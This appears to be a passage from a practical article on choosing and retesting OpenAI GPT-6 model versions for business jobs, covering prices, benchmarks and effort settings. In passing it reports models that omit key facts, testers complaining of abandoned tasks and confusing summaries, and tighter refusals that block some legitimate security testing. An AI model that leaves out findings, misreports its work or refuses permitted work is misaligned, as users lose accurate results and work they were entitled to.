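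The comparison changed again on November 17 with the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra's input and output prices fell by 20%, which made it worth reconsidering for jobs where GPT-6 Astra had been slightly too expensive. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Astra gained five points on version 5 of the index and Sol gained two. GPT-6.2 Sol therefore matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task, but the gap between the current Astra and Sol grew from two points to five.

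For coding, however, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost, according to Newsroom America. Software teams therefore had a reason to try moving work from Astra to Sol, while teams doing research or professional work had a reason to consider moving it from Sol to Astra. Law firms probably had the strongest reason to retest Astra. Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, said that GPT-6.2 Astra completed more than three times as many tasks as GPT-6 Astra on its legal benchmark and used 34.5% fewer output tokens.

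### Why an upgrade can lower quality

GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on the Coding Agent Index, although its overall score was higher. Artificial Analysis traced the fall to a 14-point drop on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, which tests answers to questions about software. GPT-6.2 Sol was more likely to omit key facts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same as its predecessor on the Coding Agent Index.

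An average can hide the change that matters to a particular customer. The heating company should worry most about code review, because a review that misses a serious bug can look as tidy as one that finds it. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol have the same token prices, so switching would save nothing per token, and the company should keep GPT-6.1 Sol for code review until a trial shows that GPT-6.2 Sol misses no more bugs. It could still move the monthly sales report to GPT-6.2 Sol if the trial for that job goes well.

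OpenAI promoted both 6.2 models as needing fewer output tokens. Training a model to write less could also make it leave out more, which could explain the drop on this test, but nobody has shown that it does.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers also complained of unproductive loops, abandoned assignments and confusing summaries, though they praised Astra for finding problems that other models had missed. In one case, days of attempted improvements reportedly left a software project performing worse. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in the three or four days before launch, which some reviewers had probably missed. A trial on a preview version may therefore need repeating on the released one.

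An upgrade can also cost more at the same effort setting. In Willison's pelican test, a drawing at max effort cost 63 cents on GPT-6 Astra and 89 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra, even though GPT-6.2 Astra has a lower price per token. At high effort, the cost fell from 18 cents to 12. The test included only one drawing per setting, but a company that upgrades should retest its effort settings instead of copying them.

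A new model's safeguards can block work that the old version did. OpenAI tightened the limits on high-risk cybersecurity requests in the 6.2 models and acknowledged that this would restrict some legitimate security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). If the software team uses Sol to look for weaknesses in the online shop, its trial should count refusals as failures. The newest model in the family, GPT-6.2 Cyber, is a more specialized option, which OpenAI has opened to eligible customers through its API, Codex and Amazon Bedrock, as 格隆汇's *OpenAI正式推出新模型GPT-6.2 Cyber* (2026) reported on December 2. Its release gives an ordinary company no reason to reconsider which model handles its invoices or sales reports.

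### Deciding when to retest

OpenAI released new GPT-6 models on four dates between September 22 and November 17. Retesting every job each time would cost many companies more than it saved. A release is worth testing if it changes the price or quality of a model the company uses, or makes a neighboring tier a plausible replacement. Luna hasn't changed since September, so a company can keep using it for the invoices it reads well until a better model costs about as little.

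The company can avoid a forced retest by naming an exact version, such as `gpt-6.1-sol`, in its API requests, but it then has to watch for the date when OpenAI withdraws that version. Workspace administrators also have some control in ChatGPT. EconoTimes reports that eligible Enterprise and Edu customers need an administrator to enable the 6.2 models.

A company with a saved set of jobs and answer keys can do a first check of a new model in an afternoon. The heating company might run 100 old jobs of each kind and look only for large changes, then run a full trial where the saving or the risk justifies it. It should add recent jobs every few months and set some aside that nobody uses when writing instructions. Otherwise, staff may gradually fit the instructions to the saved jobs, and the pass rate will rise without any improvement on new work.
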